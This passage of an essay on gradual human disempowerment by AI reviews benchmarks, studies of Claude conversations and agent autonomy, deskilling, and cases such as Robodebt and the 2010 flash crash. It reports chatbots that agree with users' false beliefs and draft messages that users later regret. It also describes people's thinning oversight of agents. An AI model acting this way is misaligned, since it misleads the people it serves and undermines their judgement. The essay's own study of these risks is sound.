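Both benchmarks measure the quality of answers, which is a proxy for how the answers affect people. An answer can encourage learning even if the user learns nothing. A chatbot might give the man in the flat excellent advice about loneliness every evening and earn full marks for close relationships, even though it is the reason he no longer phones his sister. To detect such effects, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who didn't use the chatbot.

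Using models as judges adds another problem. Sibley's man without taste learned to say the right thing about vases by working out generalisations, and having one model grade another's benchmark answers is a bit like asking a second such man to grade him. If both models learned from similar text, they may share the same mistakes and confidently agree with each other. Comparing the judges' grades with people's would reveal some of these mistakes, but only those that people would notice.

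I would still rather developers used these benchmarks than had none.

Bad advice can do harm whether or not good advice helps, and a model that scores badly on tests for manipulation is worth avoiding. Goodhart's law applies to the scores too, which is one reason Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

### Writing that pleases readers and sounds alike

Beauty is hard to measure one work at a time, because AI can improve each work while making the whole collection duller. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers found better written and more enjoyable, but the stories were also more alike. Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee found something similar among artists who posted pictures online. Those who adopted image generators got more favourites per view. The average novelty of their subjects fell, although their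 most novel pictures became more novel.

Variety is a property of a collection of stories, so readers who rate one story at a time cannot detect its loss. Maximising their ratings therefore does not account for variety, even if every reader has excellent taste.

Researchers disagree about how far language models have converged on similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They saw this as a long-term threat to human creativity and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models.

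In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. Some answers used several metaphors, but among the 617 that used only one, the river's share was 85%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

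Their more important criticism concerns the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of two answers to the same prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs already passed the threshold that was supposed to indicate convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

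Neither paper compared the models with people. Marcus Aurelius called time a river in the second century, and many people in a group might well choose the same metaphor. But a few models now answer millions of people, so a habit that would be harmless in one writer could spread much further.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. This matters for premise 3 because it suggests that the models can produce the alternatives, but the default settings suppress them. Users can ask for a stranger metaphor, but most probably won't, and a company that earns money from satisfied users has little reason to ask on their behalf.

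### Better ways to describe what people value

If the fault lies partly in how people describe their values to machines, a better description might help. *Full-Stack Alignment* compares three approaches.

The most common approach is to record people's preferences, for example by training a model on which of two answers they like better. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that a recorded preference leaves out the reason for it. Someone who puts work before family looks the same in the data whether they are ambitious or under pressure from a boss, and an addict's choices look like anyone else's.

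Another approach is to write values down in ordinary language. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written "constitution" and is then trained on the results. OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. These documents mainly record what the company wants, though in one experiment about a thousand members of the public helped draft principles and could vote on one another's proposals. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that such text leaves too much to the model's interpretation. Vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching, and political slogans can pass for values. An AI moderator that follows a rule against slurs may ban the minorities who have reclaimed them.

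As an alternative, the paper proposes "thick" models of value, which capture why people hold their values and how those values fit together. Such a model should distinguish a lasting value from a passing taste or a compulsion, represent things that people value collectively, and apply people's reasons for their values to new cases. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and stop recommending whatever would most extend their life.

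Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, who co-wrote the paper, had already tried one version with about 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each participant how an AI system should respond to a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion, and kept asking until it could describe what the participant thought deserved attention in that situation. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. The researchers drew these judgements as arrows between values. In the resulting "moral graph", the highest-ranked values are those that people saw as wiser than the others.

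Agreement here means agreement about which values are wiser, which is more informative than a vote on abortion. Nearly nine in ten participants also felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but feeling represented is only a proxy for being represented. The chatbot worded the values, so participants may have approved of a more eloquent version of their own views. A study of a few hundred people considering a handful of requests also can't show how well the method would work in a hospital.

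*Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also face an objection that the paper raises against preferences. Economists who try to exclude distorted preferences need a view of the good life to decide what counts as a distortion. Anyone who builds a thick model has to decide what counts as a value, which seems to require much the same kind of judgement. The paper proposes to constrain the form that values take without choosing among them, but classing one person's devotion as a value and another's as a compulsion already involves such a choice.

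Plain text may also work better than *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests. Hoang's definition of "your own ability" was a single unstructured paragraph, and it changed Astra's behaviour completely. As models get better at reading, the lack of formal structure matters less. But Hoang could write the paragraph only after noticing what had gone wrong, so it was also the kind of patch that the paper criticises.

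None of these methods changes what an institution pays for, so *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that institutions, as well as AI systems, adopt richer descriptions of value. The hospital's funders would then pay for patients resuming their normal lives. Its auditors would need a way to tell whether this had happened, and they would probably ask for something they could count.

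## What the use of deployed systems shows

To learn how chatbots affect people, and not only how good their answers are, researchers have to study how people use them in everyday life, without assigned tasks. AI companies hold most of the relevant records and have published analyses of some.

### Beliefs, judgements and actions in 1.5 million conversations

Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues wrote *Who's in Charge?*, the first large study of situational disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

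They looked for three kinds of distortion. A chatbot can distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It can distort value judgements if a user keeps asking whether they are a good person and accepts its answer. It can distort actions, for example when a user asks what to text a girlfriend, sends the reply word for word and comes back for the next message.

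Language models did the rating so that nobody had to read private conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For actions, "mild" covered someone who asked for advice on a minor decision, and "severe" covered someone who handed over many decisions in several areas of life. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. The rates are rough because this standard is lenient. On a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for everything except the severe cases.

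The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe ratings for value judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

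All these figures measure the potential for harm. As the paper points out, a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has similar potential to mislead the patient but usually doesn't. Someone who asks Claude for a break-up message may get one that expresses exactly what they feel.

The researchers searched separately for signs that harm had actually happened. They found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of the sampled conversations (about 720) and had acted against their own values in 0.018% (about 270). Some users in the first group ended relationships or prepared public announcements about conspiracies. Some in the second sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgements. The true numbers are probably higher, since few people who regret sending a message go back to tell the chatbot.

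Users mostly asked for this treatment. They sought verdicts and scripts, and seldom pushed back. Claude agreed with users' existing beliefs more often than it made things up. The study didn't compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or internet forums, where people can get the same treatment, so it can't show whether someone who asks Claude about a boyfriend ends up with a judgement that is less their own than if they had asked a friend.

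It also looks at each conversation in isolation, which makes dependence hard to assess. Among conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed. A chatbot might be the best company available to a man who no longer leaves his flat, or one reason he stays there, and a single transcript would look much the same in both cases.

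### Why approval is a poor warning

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Nobody knows why the rates rose. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, and a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Personal topics became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people giving ratings may also have changed, because a better model makes fewer basic mistakes for people to complain about.

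Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when users had actually adopted a false belief, but it was well below average when they had acted against their own values. The low approval is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify such actions. Ratings may therefore help identify messages that users regret, but they won't reveal delusions that users still hold.

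This matters for premise 3 because developers use people's preferences to train models. They often do this with a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people prefer and then supplies the reward during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They chose 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to lead a model to take over a user's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. The preference model then picked the best answer from larger and larger samples. As the samples grew, disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common among its picks. They should have become more common if the preference model favoured them.

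A reward that is neutral towards people's autonomy is a better result than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but such a reward does not protect autonomy when it conflicts with something the reward favours. The test could also have missed a small effect, because the model that graded the answers sometimes classified nearly identical ones differently.

### How much people let agents do

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it work without approval, much as the hospital's managers let recommendations take effect unless a specialist objected. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

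Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is one stretch of work in response to a message. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and more encouraging than the hospital, where objections were rare. But only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. In others, the agent was too slow or the user already had what they needed. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors people missed. And people who come back 750 times presumably liked the results, so some of the difference may come from which users stayed.

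When other companies built Claude into their own products, people had some part in 87% of its actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. The overall figure was 73%, and only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself made these estimates one action at a time, so they don't measure whether the combined effect of many actions can be reversed. A company that can easily undo any single edit to its software may be unable to undo a year of edits.

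Which decisions people delegate matters as well as how many. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. By Chin and colleagues' definition, this looks more like control than loss of control, because people set the goals and a machine helps achieve them.

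People who knew more about the subject of a task delegated more. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices achieved success verifiable from the session's records 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. So the people who delegate most tend to be those best able to judge the result, and the arrangement depends on their keeping that ability.

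Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to their usage. Of those surveyed, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were as likely to say so as the others. These self-reports are weak evidence of learning, because laboratory experiments have found that AI can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

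In the same report, the median conversation that produced a blog post in Anthropic's chat products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single message from the user. The requests were similar. Across different kinds of output, users still left more decisions to Claude Code when the same model was doing the work, so a product's design seems to affect how much people delegate more than the model's ability does. This is partly good news because a company can change a design. But it also means that someone can lose 12 rounds of input on an article just by opening a different program, without deciding to delegate more.

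All of these figures come from a company that sells the agents, and the most detailed are about programming. A programmer can usually check whether code works by running it, but a specialist sorting referrals has no such test.

### Three months of AI in Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill through routine AI use comes from four colonoscopy clinics in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports how often doctors there found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, doctors examined patients with or without it depending on the date of the examination.

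| Period | Software in use | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, detection fell by 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

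The last row of the table shows that doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they had found without it a few months earlier, although trials generally show that such software raises detection. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined and the software made up only part of the loss, or perhaps something else lowered detection in the later period, with or without the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed, since they did 1,382 colonoscopies in those three months compared with 795 in the three months before. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software.

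Three months also seems a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and that habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software. The distinction matters for premise 2 because a clinic can reverse a lapse of attention much more easily than a loss of knowledge.

Losing a skill may not matter if something replaces it, as GPS has replaced navigating by the stars in Sharma and colleagues' example. The loss is more worrying in the clinics. After they adopted the software, their patients did better with it than without it, but a doctor who has become worse at spotting growths is less likely to notice a kind that the software misses.

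### From doing the work to watching it

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), funded by Google and a family foundation, studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Wherever these companies used generative AI, the work shifted from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, now oversee a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves.

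Jobs supervising machines vary in quality. Armstrong and Shah compare nuclear plant operators, whose work is interesting and well paid, with factory workers who mind automated machines and often earn less. They found that AI had no consistent effect on the skills workers need, and that companies varied considerably in how they chose to use it. This counts against the idea that AI affects every workplace in the same way. But they studied only early projects at large companies, mainly through interviews, so they couldn't observe what happens to supervisors' skills after ten years.

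Many processes require workers to consult experts in several departments. Companies have tried using AI to predict what those experts would say from their past writing, a common use that gets too little attention. This saves meetings, but it also removes a chance for an expert to change their mind or mention something nobody had asked about.

Companies seem to be cutting recruitment more than existing staff. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which probably makes the change harder to reverse. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff.

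According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, Daniotti and colleagues found that AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. All of the gain came from experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but if experienced people still gain more, every firm has a good reason to hire them and leave the training of beginners to others. In time there would be fewer experienced people to hire, and premise 2 could come true in this way without anyone intending it.

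Anthropic is also an early example of the pressure on human review. By August 2026, its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees built tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. A manager can reduce these delays by hiring more people to answer the agents or, more cheaply, by letting the agents ask less often. In the earlier market-share example, a firm that waits for its people gives its rivals an advantage $s$ that grows as agents get faster.

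### Much more code and slightly more software

Programming also shows what happens to a measure when machines become very good at raising it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that finish a line of code to agents that work alone.

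| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready to use) | 1.3 times |

Releases of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the additional apps were poor, or people need more time to find them.

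The closer a measure is to what people want from software, the less AI improved it. A manager who counted commits would report that AI had nearly tripled programmers' output, while one who measured how much people used the software might see no change. This can happen without anyone cheating. Lines of code used to be a tolerable proxy because writing them took effort, and people seldom made that effort for software nobody wanted. Without the effort, the amount of code is only weakly connected to whether people want the software. Waiting times at the hospital may have been a good proxy for care for the same reason, until software made them easy to shorten.

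Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this is. If $A$ is the amount of code, $H$ is the human effort spent on it, and both start at 1, then output is

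$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. If each input earned what it added at the margin, doubling the code would also raise people's share of the income from 50% to 89%. So while people are the bottleneck, AI could increase their bargaining power. This would end once machines could do the reviewing too.

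The study isn't a randomised trial, although the researchers ran the same analysis on developers who adopted tools without AI and found no comparable effect. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and it can measure quality only indirectly.

### What the labour share can show

If machines were displacing people across the whole economy, the effect might show up in labour's share of income. In the US national accounts, employees' pay and benefits have recently made up slightly more than half of gross domestic income, down from a peak of about 58% around 1970.

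This is only limited evidence that AI is replacing workers. The share was falling long before chatbots were widely used, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms, among other things. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, by making chip companies very profitable. The figure also leaves out most of what self-employed people earn from their own work, which is one reason it is lower than the figure of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for payments to labour.

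A share of income also does not measure influence. Theory links wages to influence because institutions serve people whose work they need, but a few irreplaceable workers may have more leverage than many who are easily replaced. In the earlier formula for labour taxes, if capital's share rises from 40% to 50%, the most a government could collect falls from about 46% of GDP to 40%. That government would still depend heavily on the wellbeing of workers such as bus drivers.

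A steady labour share wouldn't be very reassuring either. If wages rise early in automation and collapse late, as in the model Kulveit and colleagues include, or if people gain for a while from being the bottleneck, the share could hold steady and then fall with little warning. It is better evidence that people have lost economic influence than that they are about to lose it.

### How to tell help from loss of control

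Most of these records count use, output or income, which could change in the same way whether AI was helping people or displacing them. The indicators proposed by Kulveit and colleagues partly share this problem. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) points out that their paper also leaves open what level of any indicator should prompt action. Better data would come from situations where help and loss of control should produce different measurements.

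| What to record | If AI is helping | If people are losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with the AI switched off | Slower, but about as good as before | Worse, with few people able to retrain the others |
| Reviewers' response to planted errors | They catch most of them | They approve most of them |
| Time and cost of giving the system a new goal | Small and stable | Rising each year |
| Users' view of their decisions months later | They still agree with them | They regret them or can't explain them |

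An organisation could collect much of this fairly cheaply by switching off its assistants for a few randomly chosen teams each year and comparing their work with everyone else's. The Polish clinics came close to this, and random assignment from the start would have removed much of the doubt about their results. Chatbot companies could ask consenting users whether they still stood by a decision six months later, and compare their answers with those of people who had asked a friend.

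The time and cost of giving the system a new goal is probably the most important of the four measures, because it tests premise 2 directly and doesn't depend on whether anyone is unhappy with the present goal. It is also the easiest to neglect, since an organisation that is satisfied with its software has no reason to measure it. The hospital's board could have asked every year for a small change, such as giving priority to patients who live alone, and recorded how long it took.

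## Institutions that handed over decisions

Few organisations measure how hard it would be to take back a decision they have delegated, but some have had to take one back. In those cases, inquiries and court cases show roughly when people noticed the problem, who objected and how long the reversal took. Two of the best-documented examples come from welfare agencies whose software was far simpler than today's AI.

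### Robodebt

Australians on benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and the government cuts their payments if they earn too much. Staff at the Department of Human Services used to compare these reports with tax records and investigate the mismatches. They completed about 20,000 reviews a year, according to a later Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). In 2015 the department piloted an automated version of these checks, which critics called Robodebt, and put it online in September 2016. By Christmas it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about fifty times the old rate, LSJ reports.

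According to Information Age, the software's main calculation divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. If the estimate didn't match what they had reported, the software raised a debt. Suppose a woman earns A\$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The software counts her as earning A\$1,000 in each of them and bills her for the benefits.

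Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A\$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A\$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A\$2,000 each. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving a notice.

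Before automation, staff could ask an employer for pay records when the figures didn't match. The new system left this to recipients, who might have to find payslips from six years earlier, and used the average if they couldn't. Hardly anyone was left to check the output, so automation bias was not the main problem. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

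Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. But these came from the tribunal's lower tier, which didn't publish its decisions, and each one settled only one person's debt. The department didn't contest them in the upper tier, where a defeat would have been public, and it kept averaging everyone else's income. Several watchdogs also failed to stop the scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, quotes the Commissioner on the "dishonesty and collusion" that hid the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

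Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government relied on averages alone until November 2019. In 2020 it cancelled the debts, settled a class action for a reported A\$1.2 billion and apologised. The Conversation credits activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid lawyers with winning this remedy. The practical change was small because staff still knew how to find the additional proof they now needed before raising a debt.

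Robodebt was hard to undo because ministers wanted savings and officials protected the scheme that promised them. The reasons in the theoretical argument did not apply, since no rival agency was growing faster and the staff had not lost an essential skill. Robodebt also fits premise 1 poorly, because the Commissioner found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, which makes it hard to call this a reasonable handover that went wrong.

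### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked their claims afterwards. It used a risk-scoring program to pick out some claims for closer examination. From 2012, according to NL Times (2020), the office regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in any document incorrectly, and treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons and demanded back what it had paid.

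Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes how fines for late payment raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000 and their two daughters went into care. Counts of children the authorities removed from affected families range from just over 1,600 to 3,104. Neither figure shows how many would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

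Officials reviewed the claims that the program flagged, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials couldn't see why a claim had received a high score. They could still look for mistakes on the form, and since any mistake might count as fraud, a careful reviewer could easily make things worse for the claimant.

Until October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court held that the law required full repayment however small the error, so appeals mostly confirmed the debt. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). A second inquiry found that the hunt for fraud had gone on for years largely unnoticed, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t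 was “blind to the people”* (2024).

Parents and their lawyers had noticed the problem. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking questions. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Repairing the damage has been much slower than changing the policy. Of 722 families who asked for help with children in care, 30 had gained more visiting rights by early 2024, and in 23 cases the children had returned home.

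Simple automation was enough to cause harm in both countries, because officials attached severe consequences to crude results. More capable software might have done less harm. A language model given the Australian woman's payslips would probably have detected that she had worked for half the year. In the Netherlands, the harshest part was a rule that people wrote and judges upheld, so the case is better evidence about unforgiving institutions than about machines. Both cases support Jedlička's objection that the gradual scenarios leave out resistance, although the resistance took years to succeed.

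### The crash of 6 May 2010

In one case from financial markets, everyone noticed the problem within minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company wanted to sell 75,000 stock futures contracts worth about \$4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes how the company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, in which people and software had taken account of price and time, took more than five hours.

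The company had in effect used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. It was a poor proxy that afternoon, because high-frequency trading firms were buying the contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes. Share prices followed, and some shares sold for a cent and others for \$100,000.

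Critch and Russell credit people with reversing the damage, and exchanges did cancel more than 20,000 of the most absurd trades afterwards. But an automatic safeguard stopped the fall in the futures market by pausing trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and prices recovered. People had decided in advance that trading should pause when a market fell that fast.

About five weeks after the crash, the SEC extended the idea by approving five-minute pauses for any large company's shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013, price bands for individual shares replaced these pauses, and new market-wide halts applied when the main index fell by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. Falls of 7% halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and trading then resumed in an orderly way. But on 24 August 2015 the price bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, and with so many securities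 frozen, traders struggled to work out what some funds were worth.

These measures gave people time to think when something unusual happened, but did not put them back in charge of individual trades, which would have been much harder. They were also unusually easy to adopt, because the losers were wealthy investors who knew at once that they had lost money, and because the regulator could bind every exchange. No exchange could therefore gain the advantage $s$ from the earlier market-share example by refusing to pause. Many harmful handovers would lack these features.

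### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the rank of minister and responsibility for public procurement, promising tenders free of corruption. Diella had previously helped citizens use the government's website. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that a state agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

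It is unclear what Diella has been able to decide. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running it, and the government gave few details of how people would oversee it. Nobody seems to have documented a contract that it awarded alone. Even if the purpose was to remove human discretion from tenders, people still choose what to buy, write the requirements and maintain the software.

The people behind Diella have become the main problem. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency behind Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the minister a smokescreen for the diversion of public money. Rama still defended Diella at the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September 2026, saying it would make public services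 more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). By the end of October, the columnist Gëllçi was welcoming signs that Rama had begun to understand what Diella really was (*Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella*), but it is uncertain whether Diella's role has changed.

Diella is therefore weak evidence that a government has lost control to a machine. It shows that a government can announce a handover without making one, so counting announcements would overstate how much states have delegated. If a minister can attribute an unpopular decision to software, voters may also find it harder to hold anyone responsible, even when a person made the decision.

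### Mathematicians and the purpose of proof

By September 2026, AI systems could solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI could solve the problems, but argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

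The proxy used to be a good one because solving a famous problem usually took a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until it could go into a textbook. A machine can now supply the solution without anyone going through that process. Lines of code became less useful as a measure in much the same way. The medallists add that companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. They fear that a flood of true statements could "destroy fertile ground", because students learn by working on problems, and ideas survive only if people care enough to develop them.

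*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives a good example of such learning. At about 11, Timothy Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. The attempt failed, but it helped him understand the subject much better when he met it later at school. Even so, Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, refused to sign the letter. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others seek understanding mainly to solve problems. Gowers doesn't want to call the second attitude wrong. If he is right, mathematics has always had several purposes, and the machines threaten them in different ways.

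More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents two critics. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have spent decades counting papers and citations. On this view, it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what the institutions rewarded. This is the wrong-reward reading of premise 3, and it seems to describe the case best. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that nobody regrets losing the skills that GPS made obsolete. The GPS comparison doesn't fit the many mathematicians who want to know why a theorem is true, since people use GPS to get somewhere.

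Companies outside mathematics took up this work without any department voting to hand it over, whereas the hospital itself delegated its referrals. Mathematicians still control whom they hire, what they publish and which work they honour. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) describes an emerging view among journal editors that they should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it AI produced. Hiring and prize committees, which have long used publications as a proxy for ability, would then need another way to judge people.

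The organisers of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. In response, they limit each author to five submissions, publish every submission with its authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and the author must be visible and give the talk themselves. Under STOC's instructions, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, though they don't have to watch it. Everyone may use AI if they disclose it.

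Submissions have risen sharply despite the limit. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The public list from STOC contains 1,665. The video may protect the conference's purpose better, because it tests understanding more directly than a paper does. It is still a proxy, and authors could rehearse an AI-written explanation, but learning to give a convincing half-hour talk would probably teach them something. A similar hope lies behind Sanderson's (2026) proposal, in *If math is more than proof*, to give academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. If universities counted these explanations, academics would presumably produce a great many of them.

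Other conferences have responded differently. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take responsibility for it (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). STOC's organisers call their rules experiments. It's too early to know whether these rules will preserve understanding, and the medallists' declaration doesn't measure how much has already been lost. But these institutions acted within months, while most of their members could still tell having a proof from understanding it.

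### States that live on oil

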